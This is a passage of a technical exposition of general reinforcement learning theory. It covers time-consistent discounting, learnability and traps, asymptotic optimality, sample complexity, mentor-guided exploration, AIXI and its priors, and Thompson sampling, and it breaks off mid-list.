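An optimal policy, by definition, attains the highest value after every history, including the one at the next step. Majeed's statement that the policy a general agent learns is "not valid for the next time-instance" therefore can't be literally true of an optimal policy.

Hutter's 2014 paper uses a weaker definition, which requires only that the policy have the highest value at the start. Such a policy is still optimal after every history it can reach. Suppose it had a 1/4 chance of reaching some history three steps later, and its value there was 0.2 below the optimum. With $\gamma = 0.9$, correcting what it does from that history on would raise its starting value by $0.9^3 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.2 \approx 0.036$, so its starting value couldn't have been the highest. This argument doesn't apply to histories that the policy can never reach, and after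 those it may do anything.

An agent can learn and change its choice of action without changing its policy. In the two-arm problem, the Bayes-optimal agent switches from arm 1 to arm 2 when the evidence against arm 1 is strong enough, but its policy specified from the start that it would switch after such a history.

What the agent has learned from experience may not carry over. Suppose the hidden string begins 0110. The policy that matches every bit is still right at step 4, but an agent that has discovered the first three bits knows only what it should have done at steps 1 to 3, which doesn't help it choose at step 4. Majeed comes closer to this elsewhere in his thesis, where he says that the agent may never be able to reuse a policy derived for one history after any other.

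### When an agent abandons its own plan

In one exception, an agent makes the best possible plan for a known environment but later prefers a different one. This can happen when the agent doesn't discount geometrically. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give a human example. Many people would rather have \$110 in 31 days than \$100 in 30 days, but thirty days later they choose \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow.

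Hyperbolic discounting can produce this reversal. Suppose a payment $n$ days away has weight $1/(1 + 0.2n)$. Thirty days before the \$100 is due, it is worth $100/7 \approx 14.3$ and the \$110 due a day later is worth $110/7.2 \approx 15.3$. When the thirty days have passed, the \$100 is worth 100 and the \$110 is worth about 91.7. With geometric discounting the order can't change, because the later payment always has $\gamma$ times the weight of the earlier one.

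In another of their examples, an agent can either wait, which gives no reward, or collect a one-time reward of 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. Suppose the agent weighs the current and next rewards equally and ignores all later ones. At step 1 it decides to wait and collect 2/3 at step 2. But at step 2 it prefers to wait and collect 3/4 at step 3. The same thing happens at every later step, so the agent never receives any reward, even though it always follows the plan that looks best at the time.

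An agent that discounts geometrically with $\gamma = 0.9$ plans at the start to collect at step 3, where the discounted reward is $0.81 \times 0.75 \approx 0.608$, compared with 0.6 at step 2 and about 0.583 at step 4. At step 3, it still prefers 0.75 now to $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ one step later, so it carries out its plan.

To find out which ways of discounting are safe, Lattimore and Hutter let the weights change as the agent gets older. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent gives at step $k$ to a reward at step $t$. They call the weights time-consistent if the agent never changes its plans in any environment, and they prove that this happens exactly when, for every $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

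$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't affect which plan is best, so an agent whose weights change only in this way has no reason to change its plan. If the ratio between the weights for two times changes, we can offer the agent a choice between a reward at each time, sized so that it first prefers one and later prefers the other.

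The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only consistent choice if the weights depend only on how far away a reward is. The ratio between the weights for delays $n+1$ and $n$ must stay the same when both rewards are one step closer, so all these ratios are equal.

Other weights can also be time-consistent if they are tied to particular time steps. An agent that counts every reward up to step 100 equally and ignores the rest never changes its plan, even though its choices may depend on the time step. When Kim and Lee extend their results beyond geometric discounting, they give each time step a fixed weight and divide by the total weight that remains. The division rescales all the weights by the same factor, so these weights are also time-consistent.

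Small departures from consistency do limited harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss, measured with the agent's original weights, by the accumulated differences between the weights it uses at different steps. Rounding errors and ignoring rewards beyond some distant point therefore cause little loss.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that an agent that knows its preferences will change should treat its later selves as other players in a game. In the waiting example, the agent could follow the rule of collecting only at even steps. At step 1 it waits, because it knows it will collect 2/3 at step 2. At step 2 it collects, because it would not collect at step 3 and it ignores everything after that. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a stable rule exists under fairly mild conditions, but there may be several. Collecting only at odd steps is also stable, but it earns 1/2 instead of 2/3.

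### Learning and planning

With geometric discounting, then, an agent that knows the environment and has found an optimal policy can keep it, but finding one remains difficult. According to *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (Majeed and Hutter, 2021), near-optimal policies in general reinforcement learning depend on the complete history, which hinders both learning and planning.

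Planning is the problem of finding a good policy when the environment is known. In an MDP with 100 states and two actions, an agent can plan 66 steps ahead by working backwards, calculating 200 action-values for each step, or 13,200 in all. If no two histories share a state, it has to search the tree of possible histories instead. With two actions and two percepts, there are $4^{66}$ histories 66 steps ahead, or about $5 \times 10^{39}$. Majeed and Hutter attribute the difficulty to this growth and to the fact that no history repeats.

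Some environments of this kind are still easy to plan in. In the delayed-copy environment, the best action depends on a bit from further and further back in the history, but an agent that knows the rule only has to look up that bit. An agent needs the search when it has no such shortcut and must treat the environment as an arbitrary function of the history.

On learning, *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed and Hutter, 2020) makes the stronger claim that an agent cannot learn optimal behaviour without further structure, even if the sets of actions, observations and rewards are finite. The hidden bit string is an example with only two actions and two possible rewards. Majeed's thesis describes history-dependent policies as hard, if not impossible, to learn with finite computational resources. But even unlimited computation would not help an agent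 guess the next bit of a random string, because the agent lacks information. A faster computer does help a planner, which already has all the information it needs.

### Where transfer comes from

Even in an MDP, histories don't repeat. When an agent reaches a state for the tenth time, its history is longer than on any earlier visit. Q-learning works in an MDP because the Markov property guarantees that all histories ending in the same state have the same best actions. The agent can therefore use what it learned after one of these histories when it meets another, and we rely on the same guarantee when we say that it has "returned" to a state.

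An agent could avoid such assumptions by treating the whole history as its state. Hutter (2009) notes in *Feature Reinforcement Learning* that this leaves out nothing relevant but is "not very useful", because it makes the environment hard or impossible to learn. He concludes that an agent has to assume at least some structure or pattern in its environment.

A single assumption can greatly increase the agent's reward. Suppose the agent knows that the hidden string repeats every three bits. It guesses the first three bits, getting 1.5 of them wrong on average, and then copies the bit from three steps earlier. Over 1,000 steps it earns 998.5 rewards on average, instead of the 500 it would earn without the assumption. No history has occurred twice, but the agent can use the assumption to relate each new history to earlier ones.

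If the assumption is wrong, the agent can do worse than guessing. Suppose the string is actually 000111000111 and so on, where each bit is the opposite of the one three steps earlier. An agent that keeps copying the bit from three steps earlier gets every answer wrong from step 4 onwards, while an agent that tosses a coin gets about half right.

It is safer to consider many patterns and shift belief towards those that predict well. Kim and Lee's agent does this with rules for predicting its own returns. Each rule applies to infinitely many histories, so what the agent observes after one history can change its predictions for histories it has not yet reached. Kim and Lee prove that the agent learns to act well if the rules it considers include a correct one.

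## Which environments an agent can learn to act well in

An assumption about the environment narrows down which ones the agent could be in. For example, if we assume that a hidden string of bits repeats every three steps, there are eight candidates, one for each three-bit pattern. We call such a set a class. With several candidates, the agent needs one policy that does well in all of them, because it has to start acting before it knows which one it is in.

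One measure of success is regret, the reward that the agent expects to lose over $m$ steps compared with the best policy for the true environment:

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu[r_1+\dots+r_m] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu[r_1+\dots+r_m].$$

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) calls a class of environments learnable if some algorithm guarantees that regret over $m$ steps grows more slowly than $m$, so the average regret per step tends to zero. For example, suppose the agent has to predict the next bit of a string at each step. The class of strings that repeat every three bits is learnable, because the agent has to guess only the first three bits. The class of all strings is not learnable, because for any policy there is a string whose every bit is the one the policy is less likely to predict, and the policy's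 regret on that string is at least $m/2$.

### Heaven and hell

Even a class of two environments can be unlearnable if the agent cannot undo a mistake. Suppose that in $\mu_1$, action 1 at the first step leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, while action 2 leads to a reward of 0 at each of those steps. In $\mu_2$ the rewards are swapped. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

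As with the two environments that shared a 1,000-step past, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in when it chooses. If it takes action 1 with probability $p$, its expected total reward over the next $m$ steps is $pm$ in $\mu_1$ and $(1-p)m$ in $\mu_2$. At least one of these is no more than $m/2$, while the best policy for each environment earns $m$, so no agent can have sublinear regret in both. The agent can tell from the first reward after the choice which environment it is in, but by then it can no longer change its rewards.

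In a larger class, every untried action can pose the same problem. The agent can't ignore the action because it might lead to heaven, but can't safely try it because it might lead to hell. Plaut and colleagues group the known solutions into three types: assume the agent can recover from every error, give it enough prior knowledge to avoid fatal errors, or let it ask for help.

### Optimal from here on

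Another response is to ask for less. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, compare the agent's value with the best value still attainable from the history it has produced. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class if, for every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

with probability 1 along the histories that $\pi$ itself generates in $\mu$. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of these gaps tends to zero:

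$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\right] \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate the difference between weak and strong optimality with two arms that give a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and 1/3. An agent that pulls the better arm except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and later powers of 2 is weakly but not strongly optimal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each exception lowers the agent's value by about 0.033 at that step, so the gap between its value and the optimal value does not tend to zero. But the gap averages only about 0.003 over the first 1,024 steps, and this average does tend to zero. A third criterion, asymptotic optimality in mean, requires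 the expected gap to tend to zero.

A self-optimizing policy must approach the optimal value along the histories that a given behaviour generates, even if that behaviour is not its own. In the strictest version, which Lattimore and Hutter use for comparison, it must do so along every infinite history. This is harder than succeeding only along its own histories, because the agent can't choose its own experiments.

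Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, arm 2 always gives either 1 or 0, and the given history contains only pulls of arm 1. A policy that never tries arm 2 loses 0.5 in value if arm 2 gives 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that tries arm 2 now loses 0.05 if arm 2 gives 0. That loss is the same at every step, so no policy is self-optimizing in both environments. If the effective horizon grows without limit, the share of value lost to a single test shrinks to zero, and a policy can be self-optimizing in both.

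Hutter proved in 2002 that if some policy is self-optimizing in a class of environments, then so is the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture of that class. His example was the class of ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can always get back to every state. For discounted rewards, the result for ergodic MDPs requires a growing horizon.

### What no agent can achieve

Lattimore and Hutter studied the class of all deterministic environments that a computer program could simulate. They proved three negative results about deterministic policies:

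| Goal | Discounting | Policies that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Strong asymptotic optimality | Any computable discount function | All |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | Any discount function | All computable policies |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | Weight $1/(t(t+1))$ on the reward at step $t$ | All |

The proofs all assume that a policy succeeds and then construct an environment where it fails, usually one that offers a better reward for something the policy never tries.

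For the first result, suppose that "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. When the agent begins a run of three downs, its value is at most $0.9^3 \times 0.5 \approx 0.36$ instead of 0.5, so a strongly optimal policy can make only finitely many such runs. Let $T$ be a step after the last one. A second environment is the same except that, after three downs in a row after step $T$, every later down gives a reward of 1. The policy never makes that run, so its observations and rewards are the same in both environments and its value stays at 1/2 or less. A policy that always plays down after $T$ would have a value of at least $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ in the second environment.

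This argument can fail for a policy that makes random choices, because nobody can determine in advance when its last run of three downs will come. Suppose the agent plays down at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. Its expected loss shrinks to zero. But the probability of three downs in a row is about $1/t$, and these probabilities add up to infinity, so with probability 1 the agent makes such runs infinitely often. The impossibility result is limited to deterministic agents. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) describes a randomised agent, Inq, that is strongly asymptotically optimal.

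The second result uses an environment that gives a reward of 1 only when the agent's action differs from the one the policy would choose. If the policy is computable, so is this environment. The policy receives no reward there, while an agent that always chose a different action from the policy's would receive 1 at every step. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a computable policy with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal.

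In the third case, an agent at step $t$ places half of its total weight on the next $t$ steps. Rewards that it can unlock only with a very long run of exploration, for example from step 1,000 to step 2,000, therefore matter to it. If it makes such runs infinitely often, each takes up half of all the steps up to the end of that run, and its average loss doesn't vanish, but if it stops, it may never find a better reward.

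With geometric discounting, much shorter bursts are enough, and Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal policy, although no program can compute it. The policy starts from a list of all the environments in the class and acts optimally for the first one that agrees with the history so far. At each step $k$, it also has a $1/k$ probability of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about $\ln k$ steps. The first million steps include roughly 14 bursts and 100 random actions.

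The agent changes its choice of environment only finitely often, because the true environment is on the list and is always consistent with the history. With probability 1, it won't settle on a wrong environment that causes serious losses, because during one of the bursts it will eventually take the actions that are optimal in the true environment for long enough to rule the wrong one out.

### Environments that allow recovery

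In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) use a stricter measure, the long-run average reward from the start, and look for environments in which an agent can still succeed by it. An agent that falls into a trap does badly by this measure. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite history, some policy can still reach the best long-run average (strictly, its upper limit). A maze without one-way doors is recoverable, but the heaven-and-hell environment is not.

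Their main condition, value-stability, also requires recovery to be fast. Suppose one agent behaves arbitrarily for $k$ steps and then acts as well as possible, while another acts optimally from the start. In a value-stable environment, the first agent's shortfall over the next $n$ steps is at most

$$d(k) + \varepsilon n, \qquad \text{where } d(k)/k \to 0,$$

for any $\varepsilon > 0$, except with a probability that depends only on $n$ and $\varepsilon$ and has a finite sum over $n$. Every ergodic MDP with finitely many states is value-stable.

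A simplified version of one of their examples shows how an environment can be recoverable without being value-stable. An agent stands on an endless ladder whose bottom rung gives a reward of 1 per step and whose other rungs give none. If it climbs 1,000 rungs and can descend only one at a time, it needs another 1,000 steps to get back. The ladder is recoverable, because the average reward reaches 0.99 after 200,000 steps. But the agent loses as much reward while descending as the number of steps it spent climbing, so the ladder isn't value-stable. It would be value-stable if a single "down" action returned the agent to the bottom.

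Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, some policy reaches the best long-run average reward in all of them. They call this policy self-optimizing too, but measure its reward from the start. It alternates between acting on its current hypothesis and testing environments that would offer a higher average. In a value-stable environment, the agent can keep the reward it loses to these tests small relative to the time elapsed. If the environments are only recoverable, some policy still comes arbitrarily close to the best average infinitely often, but its average may fall in between.

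To show why speed matters, they describe a class in which action $a$ always gives a reward of 1. In $\nu_0$, action $b$ always gives 0. In $\nu_s$, for $s = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, $b$ gives 2 once the agent has taken $a$ at least $s$ times and has taken $b$ more times in a row than it has taken $a$ in total. An agent that has taken $a$ 1,000 times must therefore take $b$ 1,001 times in a row to test for the better reward. If it is in $\nu_0$, the test lowers its average reward below 1/2. It has to repeat the test forever, since $s$ could always be larger, so no policy is optimal in the whole class. If we remove $\nu_0$, the tests eventually succeed and a suitable policy exists. Value-stability is therefore not necessary for learning, though it is sufficient.

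The class also must not be too large. Each hidden bit string is value-stable on its own, because an agent that knew the string could start matching it at once. But there are uncountably many strings, and no policy can learn them all. The strings that computer programs can generate form a countable class, so we can list them and let the agent use the first one that agrees with every bit so far. If the true string is $N$th on the list, the agent makes at most $N-1$ mistakes, since each mistake rules out at least one earlier string.

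Leike proves that in a recoverable environment, a policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean also has sublinear regret, given some conditions on the discount function. His definition of recoverability compares discounted values, which makes it very demanding under geometric discounting. Suppose a mistake leaves the agent ten steps away from a constant reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its best value is then $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ instead of 1. This loss stays the same as the agent ages, so recovery would have to become faster over time. With a growing horizon, the same delay matters less. If the reward at step $t$ has weight $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, losing ten steps reduces the value by about 5% at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step 1,000,000.

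### How long learning takes

These results concern the limit, so an agent could satisfy them and still need longer than the age of the universe. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, count the steps at which the agent's value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimum from its current history. The sample complexity is a bound on this number that holds with high probability in every environment in the class. For any $N$ candidate environments, their algorithm achieves a bound of

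$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\right),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. They don't multiply returns by $1-\gamma$. If we do, so that values lie between 0 and 1, the denominator becomes $\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)$.

Algorithms for MDPs usually count how often each action leads from one state to another. This fails when no history repeats, so the algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues tests predictions of return instead. It finds the two remaining candidate environments whose predicted returns for some policy differ most. If the difference is large, the agent follows that policy for roughly one effective horizon and compares the return with both predictions. It discards a candidate once that candidate's errors add up to more than chance would explain. If the difference is small, the agent acts optimally for the first remaining candidate.

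The bound grows with $N$ because each experiment tests only two candidates, and evidence against one may be irrelevant to the others. Lattimore and colleagues show that this growth is unavoidable in general. Their example has $N$ actions, and in the $k$th environment action $k$ is slightly better than the rest. An agent has to try the actions one by one, and no algorithm can improve on the bound by more than logarithmic factors.

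Other classes are much easier. In an MDP, one transition provides evidence about a large share of the candidates, so the number of steps needed grows at most quadratically with the number of states. The general bound for the same class grows exponentially. For some infinite classes, Lattimore and colleagues replace $N$ with the number of groups needed to cover the class, where every policy has nearly the same value in all environments in a group after every history. The class of all computable environments has no finite cover of this kind, and no finite bound exists for it.

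A combination lock shows how large $N$ can get. The code is a string of $H$ actions, each with $A$ possibilities, so there are $A^H$ candidate environments. ($H$ is the length of the code, not the effective horizon.) The agent enters its actions in blocks of $H$. After a wrong block, the lock resets and the agent receives no reward or other sign of how close it was. After the right block, it earns 1 at every later step.

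Consider what the agent would do if every block failed. In $k$ blocks it can try at most $k$ codes, so its probabilities of trying each code add up to at most $k$. At least one of the $A^H$ codes therefore has a probability of no more than $k/A^H$, and if that code is the right one, this is also the agent's chance of opening the lock within $k$ blocks. To have a 90% chance whatever the code, the agent needs at least

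$$0.9\,A^H \text{ blocks, or } 0.9\,H A^H \text{ steps}.$$

With two actions, that is about 19 million steps for a code of length 20 and about 40 trillion for a code of length 40.

The lock is recoverable because a wrong code only delays the agent. An agent that knew the code would need at most $2H-1$ steps to open the lock, with up to $H-1$ to finish a block it had started wrongly and $H$ to enter the code. The learner is slow because a failed block rules out only one code. If there were two actions and the lock clicked after every correct one, a single failed block would reveal the whole code, even though the number of possible codes would be the same.

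### Success after ruin

An agent can achieve low sample complexity by ruining its own prospects. Suppose the lock also has a button that permanently ends all reward. An agent that presses it at step 1 makes one mistake and is optimal afterwards, because no later action can earn reward, whereas an agent that searches for the code may be suboptimal for millions of steps. Lattimore and colleagues accept that in some classes the algorithm with the lowest sample complexity would go straight into a trap, and they regard this as a failure of the criterion.

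Asymptotic optimality has the same weakness. In heaven and hell, all actions are equivalent from step 2 onwards, so every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in both environments. Plaut and colleagues object that this criterion counts an agent in hell as successful, and that a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Lattimore and Hutter had raised the same problem in 2011 but thought it unavoidable in environments with traps. Asymptotic optimality tests whether an agent learns to make the best of its situation, but doesn't measure how much the agent lost in getting there.

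As a compromise, Ryabko and Hutter define an environment's worst-case value as the long-run average reward that an agent can still secure after any history. Under a condition similar to value-stability, some policy achieves at least this value in every environment of a countable class. If the worst trap still gives a reward of 0.3 per step, the agent is guaranteed an average of at least 0.3, but in heaven and hell the guaranteed average is zero.

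### Why thorough exploration is dangerous

Cohen and colleagues argue that in a dangerous world, asymptotic optimality is harmful as well as weak. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal in all environments with computable probabilities, and they assume that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value does not approach the maximum of 1.

Their theorem applies to any event that an agent might cause. They call an event accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of $k$ steps would cause the event with probability at least a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. If a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is in an environment without a heaven, then with probability 1 every event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense. For weakly optimal agents, the result covers only opportunities that recur with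 a positive long-run frequency.

The proof first shows that such an agent must try every plan infinitely often. Suppose it tried some plan only five times, although the opportunity kept coming up. There is a computable environment that is identical to the true one until the sixth attempt, after which every reward is 1. The agent's experience would be the same in both environments, so it would never make the sixth attempt or receive those rewards. It would therefore not be asymptotically optimal in the second environment, contrary to the assumption. This means the agent must keep trying even plans that might destroy it. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being fatal, its chance of surviving 10,000 of them is about 0.005%.

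One of the three wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could be missing out on something valuable. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out.

If the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer cause it "incapacitated". They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself, but argue that a person or an autopilot unable to do so would have lost a great deal of ability. Catt's thesis summarises the result as "essentially it will die". This is stronger than the theorem, because an agent in an environment with no route to destruction satisfies the theorem and comes to no harm.

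The result also depends on the size of the class of environments. An agent that can rule out in advance that a sixth attempt leads to heaven doesn't need to make that attempt. AIXI, Hutter's Bayesian agent, isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring when the likely gain no longer justifies the risk. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step it either takes the action that looks best given its beliefs or lets the mentor choose. The more it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy, the more likely it is to defer. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of deferring tends to zero.

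In the long run, Mentee's value is provably at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same history, provided that the effective horizon is bounded and Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's actual policy. Mentee may even do better than its mentor. But the guarantee doesn't make Mentee safe, because it can still fall into a trap when it acts on mistaken beliefs. And since the comparison starts from Mentee's own history, it leaves out any harm already done, as asymptotic optimality does.

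In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor, and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The test favoured Mentee because the mentor knew where every trap was.

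Plaut and colleagues start the agent and the mentor in the same state and compare their total rewards, so an early disaster counts in full. For MDPs with irreversible transitions and infinitely many states, they give an algorithm whose regret relative to the mentor and number of requests for help both grow more slowly than time. In heaven and hell, the agent would ask for help before its first action. Earlier guarantees of this kind required a finite number of states, so that the agent could eventually ask about every one.

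With infinitely many states, the agent may never see the same state twice, so it needs a measure of distance between states. Plaut and colleagues assume that what it learns in one state carries over to nearby ones, less reliably as the distance grows. The agent asks for help when nothing in its experience is close enough. If states vary along $n$ dimensions, the regret bound grows with time $T$ like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so halving the bound on average regret per step takes $2^{2n+2}$ times as long. That is 16 times as long in one dimension and about 4 million times in ten.

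## Learning a model of the environment and planning afresh at each step

An agent that never returns to a history can't build up a table of what to do after each one, but it can learn how its environment works. A rule that predicts percepts applies after every history, including those the agent has not reached. The classic agent of general reinforcement learning therefore updates its beliefs about the environment after every percept, then works out a new plan from its current history instead of reusing the old one.

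Suppose the agent has to match a hidden string of bits that has a 1 at every perfect-square step (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and a 0 at all other steps. From step 9,802 to step 9,999, action 0 earns the reward every time. At step 10,000 it fails, because 10,000 is $100^2$. An agent that repeats what has worked gets this step wrong, but an agent that has found the rule gets it right, because the rule still applies to the new history.

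### The mixture environment

The agent starts with a countable class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate environments and gives each candidate $\nu$ a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$. After history $h$ and action $a$, it predicts the next percept with the mixture environment $\xi$, which averages the candidates' predictions by their current weights:

$$\xi(e \mid ha) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h)\, \nu(e \mid ha).$$

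When the percept arrives, Bayes' rule changes the weights:

$$w(\nu \mid hae) = w(\nu \mid h)\, \frac{\nu(e \mid ha)}{\xi(e \mid ha)}.$$

After each percept, a candidate model's weight doubles if the model gave that percept twice the weighted average probability, and drops permanently to 0 if the model gave it probability 0. Each percept can therefore change what the agent expects after every later history.

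The mixture is itself an environment, so it has an optimal policy, which the Bayesian agent follows. The agent accounts for what it would learn along the way, so its plan includes an experiment if that experiment is likely to lead to enough extra reward later.

### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI is the Bayesian agent whose candidates are all the environments that a computer program can simulate. Each program $q$ reads the agent's actions and prints percepts, and its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the agent's choice in one line, for an agent that looks $m$ steps ahead and doesn't discount:

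$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{e_{t+m}} \left[r_t + \dots + r_{t+m}\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t+m})\, =\, e_{1:t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Here $U$ is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that reproduce the agent's past and then print a particular future. The alternating sums and maxima average over percepts and choose the best action at each step.

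A program that is ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times its weight. After a few dozen bits of the hidden string, the short program for perfect squares far outweighs any program that lists those bits and then does something else.

### What the agent is sure to learn

Ray Solomonoff proposed this way of predicting sequences in 1964, and Hutter extended it to agents that act. The main result bounds the total error of the mixture's predictions. If the true environment $\mu$ is in the class, then for any sequence of actions and any number of steps $n$,

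$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\sum_{e_k} \big(\mu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k) - \xi(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)\big)^2\right] \le \ln \frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

The proof uses the weight $w(\mu)$ that the mixture $\xi$ gives to $\mu$. Because of this weight, $\xi$ gives every history at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability, so the logarithm of the true probability divided by the mixture's probability never exceeds $\ln(1/w(\mu))$, however long the history gets. The expected value of this logarithm is a sum with one term per step, and each term is at least as large as that step's squared error.

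For AIXI, the right-hand side is $K(\mu)\ln 2$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for the true environment. If that program is 100 bits long, the squared errors add up to at most 69.3 over the agent's whole life, and the expected number of steps with a squared error of 0.01 or more is at most 6,931. This holds even if no state ever recurs.

The bound covers only the predictions for actions that the agent takes, however. Take again the two arms of which the first always pays 0.5 and the second always pays either 1 or 0. The agent gives probability $p$ to the better case and discounts with $\gamma = 0.9$. If it tries arm 2 once and returns to arm 1 after a failure, its expected value is

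$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.5 = 0.45 + 0.55p.$$

This exceeds 0.5 only if $p > 1/11$. An agent that starts with $p = 0.05$ will never try arm 2. It predicts arm 1 perfectly but gets no evidence about arm 2, so $p$ stays at 0.05. If arm 2's reward is in fact 1, the agent loses half the attainable value at every step.

AIXI has this weakness too. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that it learns the value of its own policy but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take.

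### Priors that fix bad behaviour for good

A bad prior can keep a Bayesian agent from ever exploring. Leike and Hutter start from any universal mixture $\xi$ and any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish. They define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. They then form a new mixture,

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi,$$

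which still gives positive weight to every computable environment. (Its weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows.)

While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts of $\xi'$ make the same predictions, so no percept can change their relative weights. After normalisation, the threatening environment keeps a weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, so deviating is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Leike and Hutter conclude that the agent follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that any deviation leads to ruin, and it will accept almost any reward above 0.01 rather than deviate.

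This "dogmatic prior" can hold AIXI to a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, although tossing a coin would get half of them right. In a bandit problem, it can keep the agent on any arm with a positive expected reward. But an agent that cares only about the next reward is not deterred by losses that come later, and Hutter's guarantee for ergodic MDPs with a growing horizon still holds.

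Another construction makes every policy optimal under the agent's prior. The agent has two actions and cares only about its first $m$ rewards. The prior is built from a universal machine that reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a mask and reverses the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1. All masks have the same weight, so on average the percepts, including the rewards, don't depend on what the agent does.

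Leike and Hutter's results show that the choice of universal machine, which determines the agent's prior, can affect how well the agent acts even in the limit, because the agent may never make the observation that would correct its error. *From AGI to ASI* mentions the common view that this choice is irrelevant in the limit, since any universal machine can simulate any other with an interpreter of fixed length. That view is sound for prediction, where a longer program for the true environment adds only a constant to the error bound.

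Requiring that a machine and a standard machine can simulate each other with short interpreters would not exclude every dogmatic machine. The dogmatic machine for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ needs only 7 extra bits to simulate the standard one, and the standard machine can simulate the dogmatic one with a short interpreter whenever $\pi$ is simple. The requirement also leaves open which machine should count as standard.

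### Thompson sampling

An agent can reduce its dependence on its prior by exploring more than the Bayes-optimal policy would. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for bandit problems, is one way to do this. In the version Leike and colleagues analyse, the agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again.

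In the two-arm example, the agent with $p = 0.05$ draws the environment with the good second arm once in 20 times on average, so with a horizon of 66 steps it first tries arm 2 after about 1,250 steps. One pull then shows which environment it is in. The agent stays with each draw for a whole horizon because some rewards require a long run of consistent actions. If it drew a new environment at every step, it would rarely enter all the digits of a combination lock's code in the right order.

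Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment. The argument has three steps:

- The agent's predictions about its own behaviour converge to the truth, as they do for every Bayesian agent.
- The weight of the true environment does not tend to zero, so the agent keeps some chance of following the policy that is truly optimal. The same holds for the optimal policy of any other candidate that keeps its weight.
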